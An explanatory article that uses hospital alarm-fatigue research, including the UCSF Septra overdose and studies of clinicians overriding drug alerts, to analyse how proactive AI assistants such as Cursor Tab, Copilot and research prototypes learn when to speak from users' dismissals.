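# What alarm fatigue research teaches proactive AI assistants that learn from being dismissed

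## What are alarm fatigue and proactive AI assistants?

Alarm fatigue, also called alert fatigue, occurs when people become less likely to respond appropriately to warnings because they receive too many, or too many irrelevant ones. Researchers have studied it mostly in hospitals, where bedside monitors sound alarms and software checks doctors' prescriptions. A proactive AI assistant decides for itself when to offer a suggestion, reminder or warning. Like clinicians, its users receive messages they did not ask for and dismiss many of them, which means they close, reject or ignore a message without doing what it suggests. In medicine, a dismissal is called an override, meaning that a clinician continues with an order or plan despite an alert.

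Some assistants use dismissals to learn when not to send messages. That makes sense if people mostly dismiss messages that aren't useful to them. Hospitals have decades of records on whether staff dismiss warnings for this reason, and some well-documented cases in which staff dismissed a correct warning.

### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013 the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old patient, Pablo Garcia, about 39 times his correct dose of Septra, a common antibiotic. Garcia, who has a rare genetic disease, was in hospital for a colonoscopy. At home he took one Septra pill twice a day. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, interviewed the staff involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case.

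The error was caused by a unit of measurement. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) recounts that a pharmacist had asked the doctor to correct her order to 160 mg, which is one pill. The ordering screen kept whichever unit the doctor had last used, which was milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so when she typed 160, she ordered 160 mg for every kilogram. For a boy weighing a little under 39 kg, that comes to 38½ pills.

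The doctor clicked out of an overdose alert, and the pharmacist clicked out of another. Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015) gives Wachter's account of what followed. A robot fetched the pills. Wachter thinks a technician pouring them from a jar would probably have stopped halfway and asked someone. The nurse was covering an unfamiliar ward and found the order strange. According to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), she thought of checking with the head nurse, who was busy, but scanned the bar code on the first pill instead. The scanner checked pills against the order, so it confirmed the wrong dose. Hours later Garcia had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing. He spent about an extra week in intensive care and survived.

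Accounts of the case differ slightly, apparently because of rounding. Salber gives 38½ pills, UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) gives 39, and PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on the US government's patient-safety website, describes a 38-fold overdose. More importantly, the primer reports that colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts".

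In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter puts the number of computer pop-ups at UCSF at 30,000 a month for doctors and 160,000 a month for pharmacists, which is more than 5,000 a day for the pharmacists.

### Three kinds of hospital warning

The alerts in the Garcia case were drug alerts, which fire when a doctor enters a prescription and warn of an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination with another medicine. The prescriber sees them first, and a pharmacist reviewing the order may see another. Interruptive alerts block the screen until the doctor deals with them, while passive ones appear in the record as an icon or flag. Overriding an interruptive alert takes a click or two, and many systems ask the doctor to choose a reason from a menu, such as that the benefit outweighs the risk or that the doctor will monitor the patient. Clinicians do not always give one. *Retrospective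 descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi Arabian hospitals, counted 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95% of all alerts, and for 37.7% the record held no reason.

Sepsis alerts differ because they usually have no order to block. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment matters a great deal. Software checks vital signs and laboratory results and flags patients who may be developing it to a nurse, a doctor or a dedicated team, depending on the hospital. A clinician can dismiss the alert by clicking "acknowledge" or simply by ordering no tests and no antibiotics. A log of clicks would record only the first kind of dismissal. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) treats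 non-response as a possible override, along with the active click.

Bedside monitors track heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading leaves its set range. Nurses hear most of these alarms. They dismiss an alarm by silencing it or carrying on with other work, and many alarms stop by themselves. Wachter gives the example of a child in intensive care whose toothbrushing registers as a heart rate of 200, although the child's blood pressure has not changed.

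PSNet cites a study of 66 intensive-care beds whose monitors produced more than 2 million alerts in a month, or about 1,000 per bed per day. PSNet gives the rate as 187 per patient per day, which most likely covers only audible alarms. Wachter reports a similar rate of one audible alert every six or seven minutes, or a little over 200 a day. PSNet also cites a 2011 *Boston Globe* investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to staff not properly heeding monitor alarms.

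### Why a rare danger produces mostly false alarms

Bad software is partly to blame for the number of alarms. But even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare enough.

Take 100,000 drug orders, of which 100 would seriously harm the patient. The base rate, the share of cases in which the danger is present, is 0.1%. Now suppose an alert fires for 90 of the 100 dangerous orders and wrongly fires for only 5% of the safe ones. (These figures are invented, and kinder than many real systems would deserve.)

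| | Danger real | No danger | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert fires | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alert | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that trigger an alert, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts for which the danger is real, here 90 out of 5,085, or 1.8%, so about 98 in 100 of these alerts are false alarms.

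The reason is that safe orders outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate on the huge group swamps a high success rate on the tiny one. If *s* is the sensitivity, *b* the base rate and *f* the share of safe cases that set off an alert, then

positive predictive value = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

At a base rate of 10%, the same detector produces 9,000 true alerts and 4,500 false ones. Its positive predictive value rises to 67% with no change to the software. To make even half the alerts true at a base rate of 0.1%, the designers would have to cut false alarms from 4,995 to 90 without losing any true ones. They usually can't, because a stricter rule also misses more real dangers.

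The share of false alarms can refer to two different quantities. Ray and colleagues distinguish the inappropriate alert rate, which divides false alarms by all alerts, from the false alarm rate, which divides them by all cases without danger. In the table, the first is 98% and the second is 5%, and both can be correct for the same product.

People can also disagree about what counts as a true alert. Ray and colleagues define positive predictive value by how many alerts "were supposed to fire". An allergy alert may be supposed to fire because the record lists an allergy, even though the patient has since taken the drug without trouble. That alert is a true positive under their definition but a false positive under the table's stricter standard, which is whether this patient is in danger. The doctor may well be right to override it under either standard.

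Suppose a doctor overrides all 5,085 alerts in the table without reading any. If we assume for simplicity that only the real dangers required a change of plan, the doctor is right 98% of the time but lets through all 90 dangerous orders that the software caught.

### A familiar term with no agreed measure

Despite having this much data, the field has not settled how to tell when alarm fatigue is present. Ray and colleagues searched for systematic reviews of electronic alerts aimed at clinicians and found 22 that reported at least one relevant measure. Only one of them, a 2017 review by Kane-Gill and colleagues, gave an operational definition, meaning a criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present. It used the number of alerts as a stand-in, which measures how many alerts people are exposed to but not how they respond.

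The others mostly reported what was easy to count. Twelve reviews gave the number of alerts, and ten gave the override rate, the share of alerts shown that clinicians override. Only three of the 22 reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate, which matters most but requires someone to check the patient's record and judge whether the clinician was correct. These counts are slightly uncertain because Ray and colleagues did not check how far the reviews drew on the same studies.

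Ray and colleagues argue that the override rate alone is not an adequate measure of alarm fatigue. They cite an earlier study of outpatient prescribing, in which alerts about drug interactions had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. If doctors had simply been worn out by alerts, they argue, one would expect similar override rates for every type. These doctors may instead have underrated the danger of drug interactions, perhaps because the alerts explained it badly. A hospital might help worn-out doctors by making alerts more specific so that fewer fire. But if doctors misjudge a danger, the hospital should make its severity clearer, and narrowing the alerts could mean that some real dangers no longer trigger one.

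*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some described clicking through alerts automatically, and one compared it to whack-a-mole. But many said they could recognise a familiar alert at a glance and cancel it, often without feeling fatigued. Some alerts that they overrode within moments were still useful because they prompted a thought. Other doctors used "fatigue" to mean nearly the opposite, that an alert took too much effort to interpret. The interviews show that a quick click can mean several things, though 20 volunteers are too few to show how common each one is.

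Ray and colleagues propose a better measure, which is a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other influences on how people respond. They acknowledge that nobody has validated it yet. It is also hard to apply because it requires a record of people's earlier behaviour and a judgement of which responses were appropriate.

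By that standard, the Garcia case cannot establish alarm fatigue, though it is often used to illustrate it, because there is no baseline for the doctor or the pharmacist. The doctor may have been worn down by earlier alerts, or she may have followed her colleagues' advice from the start, and the record of her click would look the same. The case does establish that two trained people dismissed a correct warning about a serious danger in a place where dismissing warnings was normal.

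### What a proactive assistant does

A proactive assistant works in a loop of four steps. It observes something about the user's situation, such as messages, a calendar or a document on the screen. It decides whether to speak. It receives a response, which may be silence. Then it adjusts what it will do next time. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the second step as a series of opportunities during the day. At each one, the assistant either stays silent or starts an interaction, choosing what to say and how much initiative to take. Their assistant adapts to its user through simple feedback, because badly timed help leads people to ignore an assistant's suggestions or switch the feature off.

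ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI offered as a preview to Pro subscribers, had all four steps, which OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* describes. Overnight, Pulse went through the user's past chats and, with permission, their Gmail and Google Calendar. It chose topics and presented them in the morning as cards. The user could open a card, save it, give it a thumbs up or down, or write what they wanted to see instead. Those responses helped select later cards, and OpenAI's announcement *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* promised that the user's guidance would make Pulse "more personal and useful" over time. A card that the user neither saved nor opened disappeared after a day, so ignoring one took no effort. OpenAI lists "card interactions", such as thumbs up and down, among the signals that Pulse used, but the list doesn't make clear whether scrolling past a card counted against its topic.

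OpenAI has since announced that it is retiring Pulse and has moved its proactive updates into scheduled tasks. ChatGPT gained a hub for these tasks in June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*). Since August, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to set up tasks that run when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel, or a proposed code change on GitHub is updated (OpenAI, 2026, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*). For example, ChatGPT might summarise an email announcing that registration has opened. These tasks are proactive in a weaker sense, because the user chooses the trigger in advance and the assistant has less to decide.

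Other products go further, or are about to. OpenAI's Dots can review connected apps and run checks between conversations (Southern, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, 2026). Meta's assistant Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch (Siegler, *Profoundly Proactive*, 2026), so these tools are no longer just for a few enthusiasts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a future ChatGPT that follows a user's screen, meetings and calls and could flag a potential mistake as the user types (IANS, *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance*, 2026). A user loses little by missing a Pulse card about tomato varieties, but a flag on a mistake in a contract is much closer to a drug alert, because missing it could do harm.

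Assistants differ from most hospital alerts in the fourth step. When a doctor overrides an ordinary drug alert, the same rule keeps firing until somebody at the hospital changes it. Wachter argues that hospitals should review their alerts and remove those that people click out of every time, since each unnecessary alert makes the next necessary one easier to miss. He also looks forward to software that would learn that clinicians always click out of a certain alert for a certain kind of patient, and would then stop firing it.

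That nearly describes an assistant that learns from being dismissed, and it is a reasonable response to 160,000 pop-ups a month. But the two alerts about Pablo Garcia's dose were dismissed with the same click as the pointless ones, so software that learned from the clicks alone would have counted them as two more unwanted alerts.

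## How does an assistant learn from being dismissed?

Learning from dismissals starts with a decision about costs. Suppose a useful message gains the user an amount *B*, in minutes saved for instance, and a useless one costs *C* in lost time and attention. If the message has a probability *p* of being useful, showing it brings an average gain of *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*. Silence brings zero. Showing the message is therefore the better choice when

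*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The fraction on the right is the display threshold, the estimated probability above which an assistant shows a message. It depends only on the ratio of the two amounts. A reminder that saves three minutes when it is useful and wastes one when it isn't has a threshold of 25%. If it saves nine minutes, the threshold drops to 10%. In the earlier example, 100,000 hypothetical drug orders set off 90 true alerts and 4,995 false ones. Those alerts are worth showing if the benefit of catching one dangerous order outweighs the harm of about 55 false alarms.

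The hard part is estimating *p*, and most assistants that learn from dismissals use them for that.

### Horvitz's version of the rule

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz derived the rule for LookOut, a Microsoft Research add-on to the Outlook email program. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can start an action. LookOut read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar or fill in a draft appointment.

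Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes: the software acts or does nothing, and the user wants the service or doesn't. *B* is how much better acting is than doing nothing when the user wants the service, and *C* is how much worse it is when they don't. Both depend on the situation. Interrupting someone who is deep in other work does more harm, which increases *C* and raises the threshold, while failing to help someone in a hurry does more harm too, which increases *B* and lowers the threshold.

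He also let LookOut ask the user first. A question usually annoys people less than an unwanted calendar window, but it helps less than opening the right window immediately. LookOut therefore had two probability thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two and acted above the higher one.

Horvitz's *p* was the probability that the user had a goal, whether or not they would accept help with it. LookOut estimated it by monitoring what people did. Horvitz trained the first version on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. After that, LookOut counted an email as relevant if the user opened the calendar within a set time. If it made no offer and the user scheduled a meeting anyway, it therefore gained an example of a missed chance to help. An assistant that learns only from reactions to the messages it shows gets no such examples, so its feedback is one-sided.

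### Cursor Tab

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which gives the company a huge record of acceptances and rejections. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described in 2025 how Cursor turned that record into a training signal. They used reinforcement learning, which assigns a number, the reward, to everything a model does and adjusts the model so that actions with high rewards become more common. A simplified version of their rewards looks like this:

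| What happens | Reward |
|---|---:|
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The programmer rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. This is positive when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward shows suggestions only above that threshold. Putting *B* = 0.75 and *C* = 0.25 into the threshold formula gives the same threshold. Cursor's actual rewards also account for a suggestion's size and for possible jumps to other places in the code.

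In this example, the 25% threshold comes first and the rewards are derived from it, so nobody has to measure whether a rejected suggestion loses a programmer a third of what an accepted one gains. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, started from estimates of time instead. They assumed that reading a character takes about a thirteenth as long as typing one, and that glancing at a suggestion takes about a ninth as long as a keystroke. For a five-letter suggestion, those figures imply a threshold of about 10%, compared with Cursor's 25%. They then simulated an ideal user who never mistypes and accepts every correct suggestion, and found no evidence that reinforcement learning produced faster typing than a fixed threshold. They suspect that convenience and satisfaction matter more to people than speed, in which case a *C* based only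 on time would be wrong.

Cursor's method also needs users' reactions to the current model's own suggestions, which makes it a form of on-policy training. If yesterday's model often suggested whole functions and today's mostly suggests single lines, yesterday's reactions are a poor guide to how today's model should change. Cursor therefore releases a version to users, collects their reactions, adjusts the model and releases it again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so a programmer's rejections in the morning can affect what other programmers see that afternoon. But once the model has almost stopped making a certain kind of suggestion, Cursor gets very few new reactions to that kind.

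The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30 (an invented figure), the new one would show 79 and they would still accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to 49. That is a clear improvement if every rejected suggestion was a nuisance, but we can't tell from the two percentages whether some of the suggestions no longer shown would have helped.

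### A separate filter

Another approach leaves the model that makes suggestions unchanged and adds a second model that decides whether to show its output. Jackson and colleagues cite GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, as an early example. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that Copilot calculated a score from 11 inputs and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance that the programmer would accept a suggestion. One input was whether the programmer had accepted or rejected the previous suggestion, so rejecting one could affect whether Copilot showed the next, even if the two were unrelated.

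Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tested a more elaborate filter for Copilot. In their theory, a programmer spends time *V* checking a suggestion, and accepting it saves time *S*, the time needed to write the code by hand minus the time needed to fix the suggestion. Ignoring any delay in producing the suggestion, showing it should save time overall when *p* × *S* > *V*, or *p* > *V* / *S*. This is the earlier rule with *C* = *V* and *B* = *S* − *V*.

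However, they could not estimate these times well. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation. They instead used the only quantity they could predict well, the probability that a suggestion would be accepted, and hid suggestions for which it was low.

Mozannar and colleagues used data from two weeks of work by 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth of them. They trained the filter on part of this data and tested it on another part. In the test data, it could have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

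Out of every 1,000 suggestions, programmers accepted 225. The filter would hide 529, of which they had rejected 483 and accepted 46, so it would remove a fifth of the suggestions they wanted. A more cautious setting would hide 25.3% of suggestions. Programmers had rejected 94.7% of those, so it would remove only about 6% of the wanted ones. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the stronger setting would raise the acceptance rate to 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. The counts above give a rate of 38%. These figures are retrospective, so they can't show how programmers would have behaved with the filter switched on.

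The same team found that a rejection can depend heavily on timing. In a smaller study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared. Adding those labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. Copilot's log doesn't record what a programmer is thinking about, so a filter trained on the log can misclassify a badly timed suggestion as a bad one.

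Mozannar and colleagues also tried using predicted acceptance to choose what to suggest. They took 164 programming problems with known solutions and cut each solution off at every possible point, from its first token (a word or piece of a word) to the complete code. They then used their model to predict which version a programmer was most likely to accept. The complete solution would have been the most useful. When the model's input was only a description of the problem, its predictions didn't clearly favour any length. When the input also included at least one line of existing code, the version with the highest predicted acceptance ended within the first fifth of the solution in over 60 of the problems, and was a single token in at least 40.

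Short fragments are probably accepted more often because they contain less that could be wrong. The model learned from Copilot's own suggestions, which may already have been short, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the test shows how a system can raise its acceptance rate by offering shorter suggestions.

### Reward models

Most developers don't have Cursor's traffic, but they can ask people in advance which messages they would accept. In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had language models propose tasks in response to people's computer activity. Three annotators voted to accept or reject each proposal, and the majority vote became its label. The team used 1,760 of these labelled entries to train and test a reward model, which predicts the annotators' verdict and can score new proposals without them.

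The annotators could also mark that a person needed no help, so Lu and colleagues could grade silence as correct when nobody needed help and as a mistake when somebody did. In Cursor's simplified scheme, silence scores zero either way. Lu and colleagues' reward model was less reliable about silence than about speech. It agreed with the annotators on every unneeded offer in the test set but on only 80% of the missed needs.

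Researchers usually summarise such results with the F1 score, which combines precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity) and is low if either one is low. On the team's benchmark, ProactiveBench, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a recall of 98%, but 52% of its offers were false alarms. Lu and colleagues then let GPT-4o revise each draft offer using the reward model's feedback. It made fewer offers, and its recall fell to 57%. The share of false alarms fell only to 45%, so F1 dropped from 64.6% to 56.0%. A weaker model, GPT-4o mini, improved overall with the feedback, although its recall also fell by almost half.

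Two systems from 2026 do better on the same benchmark. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small separate model to decide when to speak and which files or web pages to tell the main model about. This raised F1 for all 14 language models they tried, by an average of 16.7 points. Choosing when to speak added 3.2 points over a version that had the same extra information but spoke at every event, so most of the gain came from something other than timing. Lu and colleagues' reward model scored the results, so these points measure agreement with its predictions of what annotators would accept.

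Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate two probabilities, that the user needs help and that the user would accept it. Their system speaks when the probability of acceptance is at least

*C*<sub>FA</sub> / (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *p*<sub>need</sub> × *C*<sub>FN</sub>),

where *C*<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of failing to help. If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 25% when the need is certain and 62.5% when the need has a probability of 20%.

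Fu and colleagues report an F1 of 86.6% for their system, PRISM, against 66.5% for the best model of Lu and colleagues. Part of that gap may come from different grading methods, because the older model's scores are identical to those Lu and colleagues got from their reward model, while Fu and colleagues graded PRISM with a panel of language models. When human experts did the grading, PRISM scored 84.9% and its much larger teacher model scored 82.1%. That difference is smaller but more trustworthy.

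The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the offers rated at 30% succeed. In one test with uncalibrated estimates of need, the adjustable threshold reached an F1 of 70.3%, while a plain cutoff of 50% reached 80.7%.

Newer models still interrupt too much. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models in invented everyday situations. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.9% of the time. Across all ten, 61.2% of the unacceptable responses came too early or went too far, which explains why developers want to train assistants to hold back. But Gemini 3.8 Flash also stayed silent in 30.1% of cases, and the annotators judged about a quarter of those silences to be mistakes. A log of dismissals would miss these mistakes because the user had nothing to dismiss.

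### Learning one person's preferences

Annotators can only represent a typical user, but people differ in how much interruption they want, so some assistants adapt to each user. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, built Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen and treats engagement with a suggestion as a success and rejection as a failure. They warn that these two signals alone could teach Coco to intervene less and less, which would also reduce the feedback it gets. So Coco also searches its record for times when it stayed silent and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help, and it counts those silences as errors. This revives LookOut's idea of learning from what people do when no help is offered, although Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the search only finds times when the user might have wanted help.

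Ten people used Coco for a week, and its average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Coco made no helpful suggestions to six of them on the first day, but all six had received some by the end. The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise may come from people getting used to Coco. The score counted a miss only when the user asked Coco for help. That works for tasks like a tedious spreadsheet, but it would leave out dangers the user hadn't noticed, because people don't ask for help with those.

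Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants*, describe a system that keeps a simpler record. For each time of day and kind of activity, it counts how often speaking was right and how often silence was, and adjusts its threshold for speaking accordingly. They tested it on 32 simulated users over two weeks, with a decision every two and a half minutes. Speaking was right at only 1.1% of those moments, so the system faced the same low base rate problem as a hospital alert. Its F1 score was 30.5%, compared with 10.7% for the best competing method, but three quarters of its messages still came at the wrong moment.

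The simulated users gave feedback after every decision, even when the assistant stayed silent, which real people would be unlikely to do. When Wang and colleagues randomly deleted three quarters of the feedback, recall fell from 41% to 12.5% and precision from 25% to 17%. The main effect was that the assistant missed more of the moments when it should have spoken.

Assistants can also remember preferences. A user who complains about a reminder gives clearer evidence than one who closes it, but the complaint is only useful later if the assistant remembers it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four simulated users, with personalities taken from characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. Over 99 sessions, the users reacted to an assistant's behaviour, such as how often it contacted them unprompted. The researchers then checked whether the assistant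 chose the behaviour each user preferred.

Assistants with no memory chose correctly 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random guessing. Three memory systems that search for relevant pieces of past conversation did no better, at about 50%. A plain file of notes that the assistant reads in full raised accuracy to 59.2%. When Li and colleagues told assistants the preference outright, the assistants chose correctly at least 96% of the time, so the difficulty was in getting the preference from the history. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All four systems had stored the objection, but only the notes file supplied it when the assistant next had to decide how much to contact that user at work. With the other three systems, the assistant chose frequent contact.

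A different weakness of the notes file was that it led the assistant to apply users' preferences too widely. One user asked for personal tasks one at a time, and the assistant then presented work tasks that way too, although the user wanted those organised together. An assistant could similarly treat an objection to meeting reminders as covering medicine reminders too.

### Acceptance in place of usefulness

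In Horvitz's rule, *p* was the probability that a person wanted something done, but in most of the later systems it is the probability that the person accepts an offer. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that "a rejected suggestion may still be useful" and that their method does not account for this. Lu and colleagues define their goal as the highest possible acceptance rate. Even PRISM, which estimates need separately, counts an offer as correct only if the user both needs it and would accept it. If a miss is weighted three times as heavily as a false alarm, and the user certainly needs a warning but has only a 10% chance of accepting it, the assistant stays silent under PRISM's formula. Remembered preferences can go wrong in the same way, because a doctor who clearly asks never to see another dose alert may still need one.

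How much harm the substitution does depends on how people treat useful messages. Let *a* be the share of useful messages that they accept and *e* the share of useless ones. A message with probability *p* of being useful then has a probability of acceptance of *a* × *p* + *e* × (1 − *p*). If *a* is greater than *e*, an assistant that requires a probability of acceptance above *t* is really requiring

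*p* > (*t* − *e*) / (*a* − *e*).

Suppose *t* is 25%, as in the Cursor example, and people accept 5% of useless messages. If they accept 90% of useful ones, the assistant shows anything with more than about a 24% chance of being useful, which is almost exactly what its designers intended. Autocomplete may well have a similarly high acceptance rate for useful suggestions, because a programmer can often see at a glance whether a line of code is right. But if people accept only 30% of useful messages, the same assistant hides everything with less than an 80% chance of being useful. If they accept 25% or fewer, it shows nothing, even when the danger is certain.

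The most important number for a warning system is *a*, the share of warranted warnings that people act on. We can't determine it from the override rate alone.

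## What does a high dismissal rate say about the warnings?

Some arithmetic shows why the override rate can't tell us whether clinicians are rejecting useless alerts or ignoring useful ones. Call an alert a warranted warning if it should have changed what the clinician did, whether or not it succeeded. Let π be the share of alerts that are warranted, *a*<sub>1</sub> the share of warranted alerts that clinicians accept, and *a*<sub>0</sub> the share of unwarranted alerts that they accept. (The last two are the *a* and *e* of the previous formula, applied to warnings.) Then

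override rate = 1 − [π × *a*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − π) × *a*<sub>0</sub>].

The expression in square brackets is the share of all alerts that clinicians accept. Suppose a hospital's software shows 1,000 alerts, 100 of which are warranted, and doctors override 90% of the 1,000. The doctors may have judged every alert correctly or accepted one in ten at random.

| | Perfect judgement | Indiscriminate dismissal |
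|---|---:|---:|
| Warranted alerts accepted | 100 | 10 |
| Warranted alerts overridden | 0 | 90 |
| Unwarranted alerts accepted | 0 | 90 |
| Unwarranted alerts overridden | 900 | 810 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that are appropriate | 100% | 90% |

The indiscriminate doctors miss 90 of the 100 warranted warnings, yet nine in ten of their overrides are appropriate because nine in ten of the warnings were unwarranted. So a study that finds most overrides appropriate hasn't shown that the doctors read the warnings.

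### What reviewers found in patients' records

A pharmacist and a second reviewer usually judge a sample of overrides by checking test results, earlier prescriptions and notes against criteria that their team wrote for each type of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides, most of which reported such judgements. Across the studies, clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers considered 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston co-wrote 16 of the 23 studies, so the evidence comes from fewer places than a reader might expect.

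One of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues (2018), covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts. They overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert. It was 98% for duplicate drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but 26.4% for alerts that suggested a different medicine because of the patient's age and 2.2% for those that did so because of poor kidney function. PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) notes that the hospital had an older, home-built system, so the figures may not apply to the commercial products that most hospitals now use. A companion study of outpatients found a similar spread. The National Academy of Medicine's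 *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports that 53% of overrides were appropriate overall, ranging from 12% for kidney alerts to 92% for allergy alerts.

Prescribers can override most alerts even after a system's owners have removed many false alarms. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied such a system in 36 primary care practices, where prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts. The researchers took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, drew eight overrides at random from each, and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) appropriate. Of the other 158, 45 put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure and 34 at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a chemical that carries signals between nerves.

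Because this sample came from the heaviest overriders, it can't give a rate for prescribers in general. It may not reveal much about these prescribers' judgement either, because if someone overrides nearly everything, the appropriate share of their overrides will be close to the share of alerts that were unwarranted, as in the table above. The definition of "appropriate" was also fairly generous. Slight and colleagues checked whether prescribers had then done what they said they would, such as ordering a blood test, and found that they had in 214 of the 338 cases. Counting only those would lower the appropriate share to 43%.

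The most worrying figures come from a study by Edrees and colleagues, summarised in PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (2020). Over a year, prescribers at an academic health centre that had recently installed a commercial record system overrode 95.7% of 16,011 alerts about high-priority drug interactions. About 221 of the alerts concerned the most severe interactions. Alerts for these had once been "hard stops", which prescribers could not override. Prescribers could now override them and did so 193 times, and reviewers found only one of those overrides appropriate.

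Edrees and colleagues' overall figure of 45.4% appropriate gives too much weight to the most severe cases. The reviewers checked all 193 of those but only 371 of the other 15,125 overrides, and they judged 68.7% of the 371 appropriate. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes raises the overall figure to about 68%, nearly the same as in Slight and colleagues' sample, but the most severe cases then barely affect it.

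Two more studies allow a comparison between types of alert. Wong and colleagues (2018) examined 2,448 overrides in six intensive-care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, examined 289 overrides of kidney alerts and judged 85 (29.4%) appropriate. The table below lists these results with those of Nanji and Edrees, in order of override rate.

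| Alert | Study | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients, intensive care | Wong | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| Duplicate drugs, inpatients | Nanji | 51.9% | 98.0% |
| Drug interactions, inpatients | Nanji | 68.2% | 62.0% |
| Kidney function, outpatients | Cho | 78.2% | 29.4% |
| Allergies, inpatients | Nanji | 81.9% | 96.5% |
| Most severe drug interactions | Edrees | 87.3% | 0.5% |
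| Other high-priority drug interactions | Edrees | 95.8% | 68.7% |
| Dose, intensive care | Wong | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Kidney function, intensive care | Wong | 97.1% | 87.5% |

The last column rises and falls, whereas it would rise steadily if the override rate were a good guide to the quality of alerts. The mismatch is clearest in the last two rows, where prescribers overrode both types of alert almost every time, but the kidney overrides were twice as likely to be appropriate.

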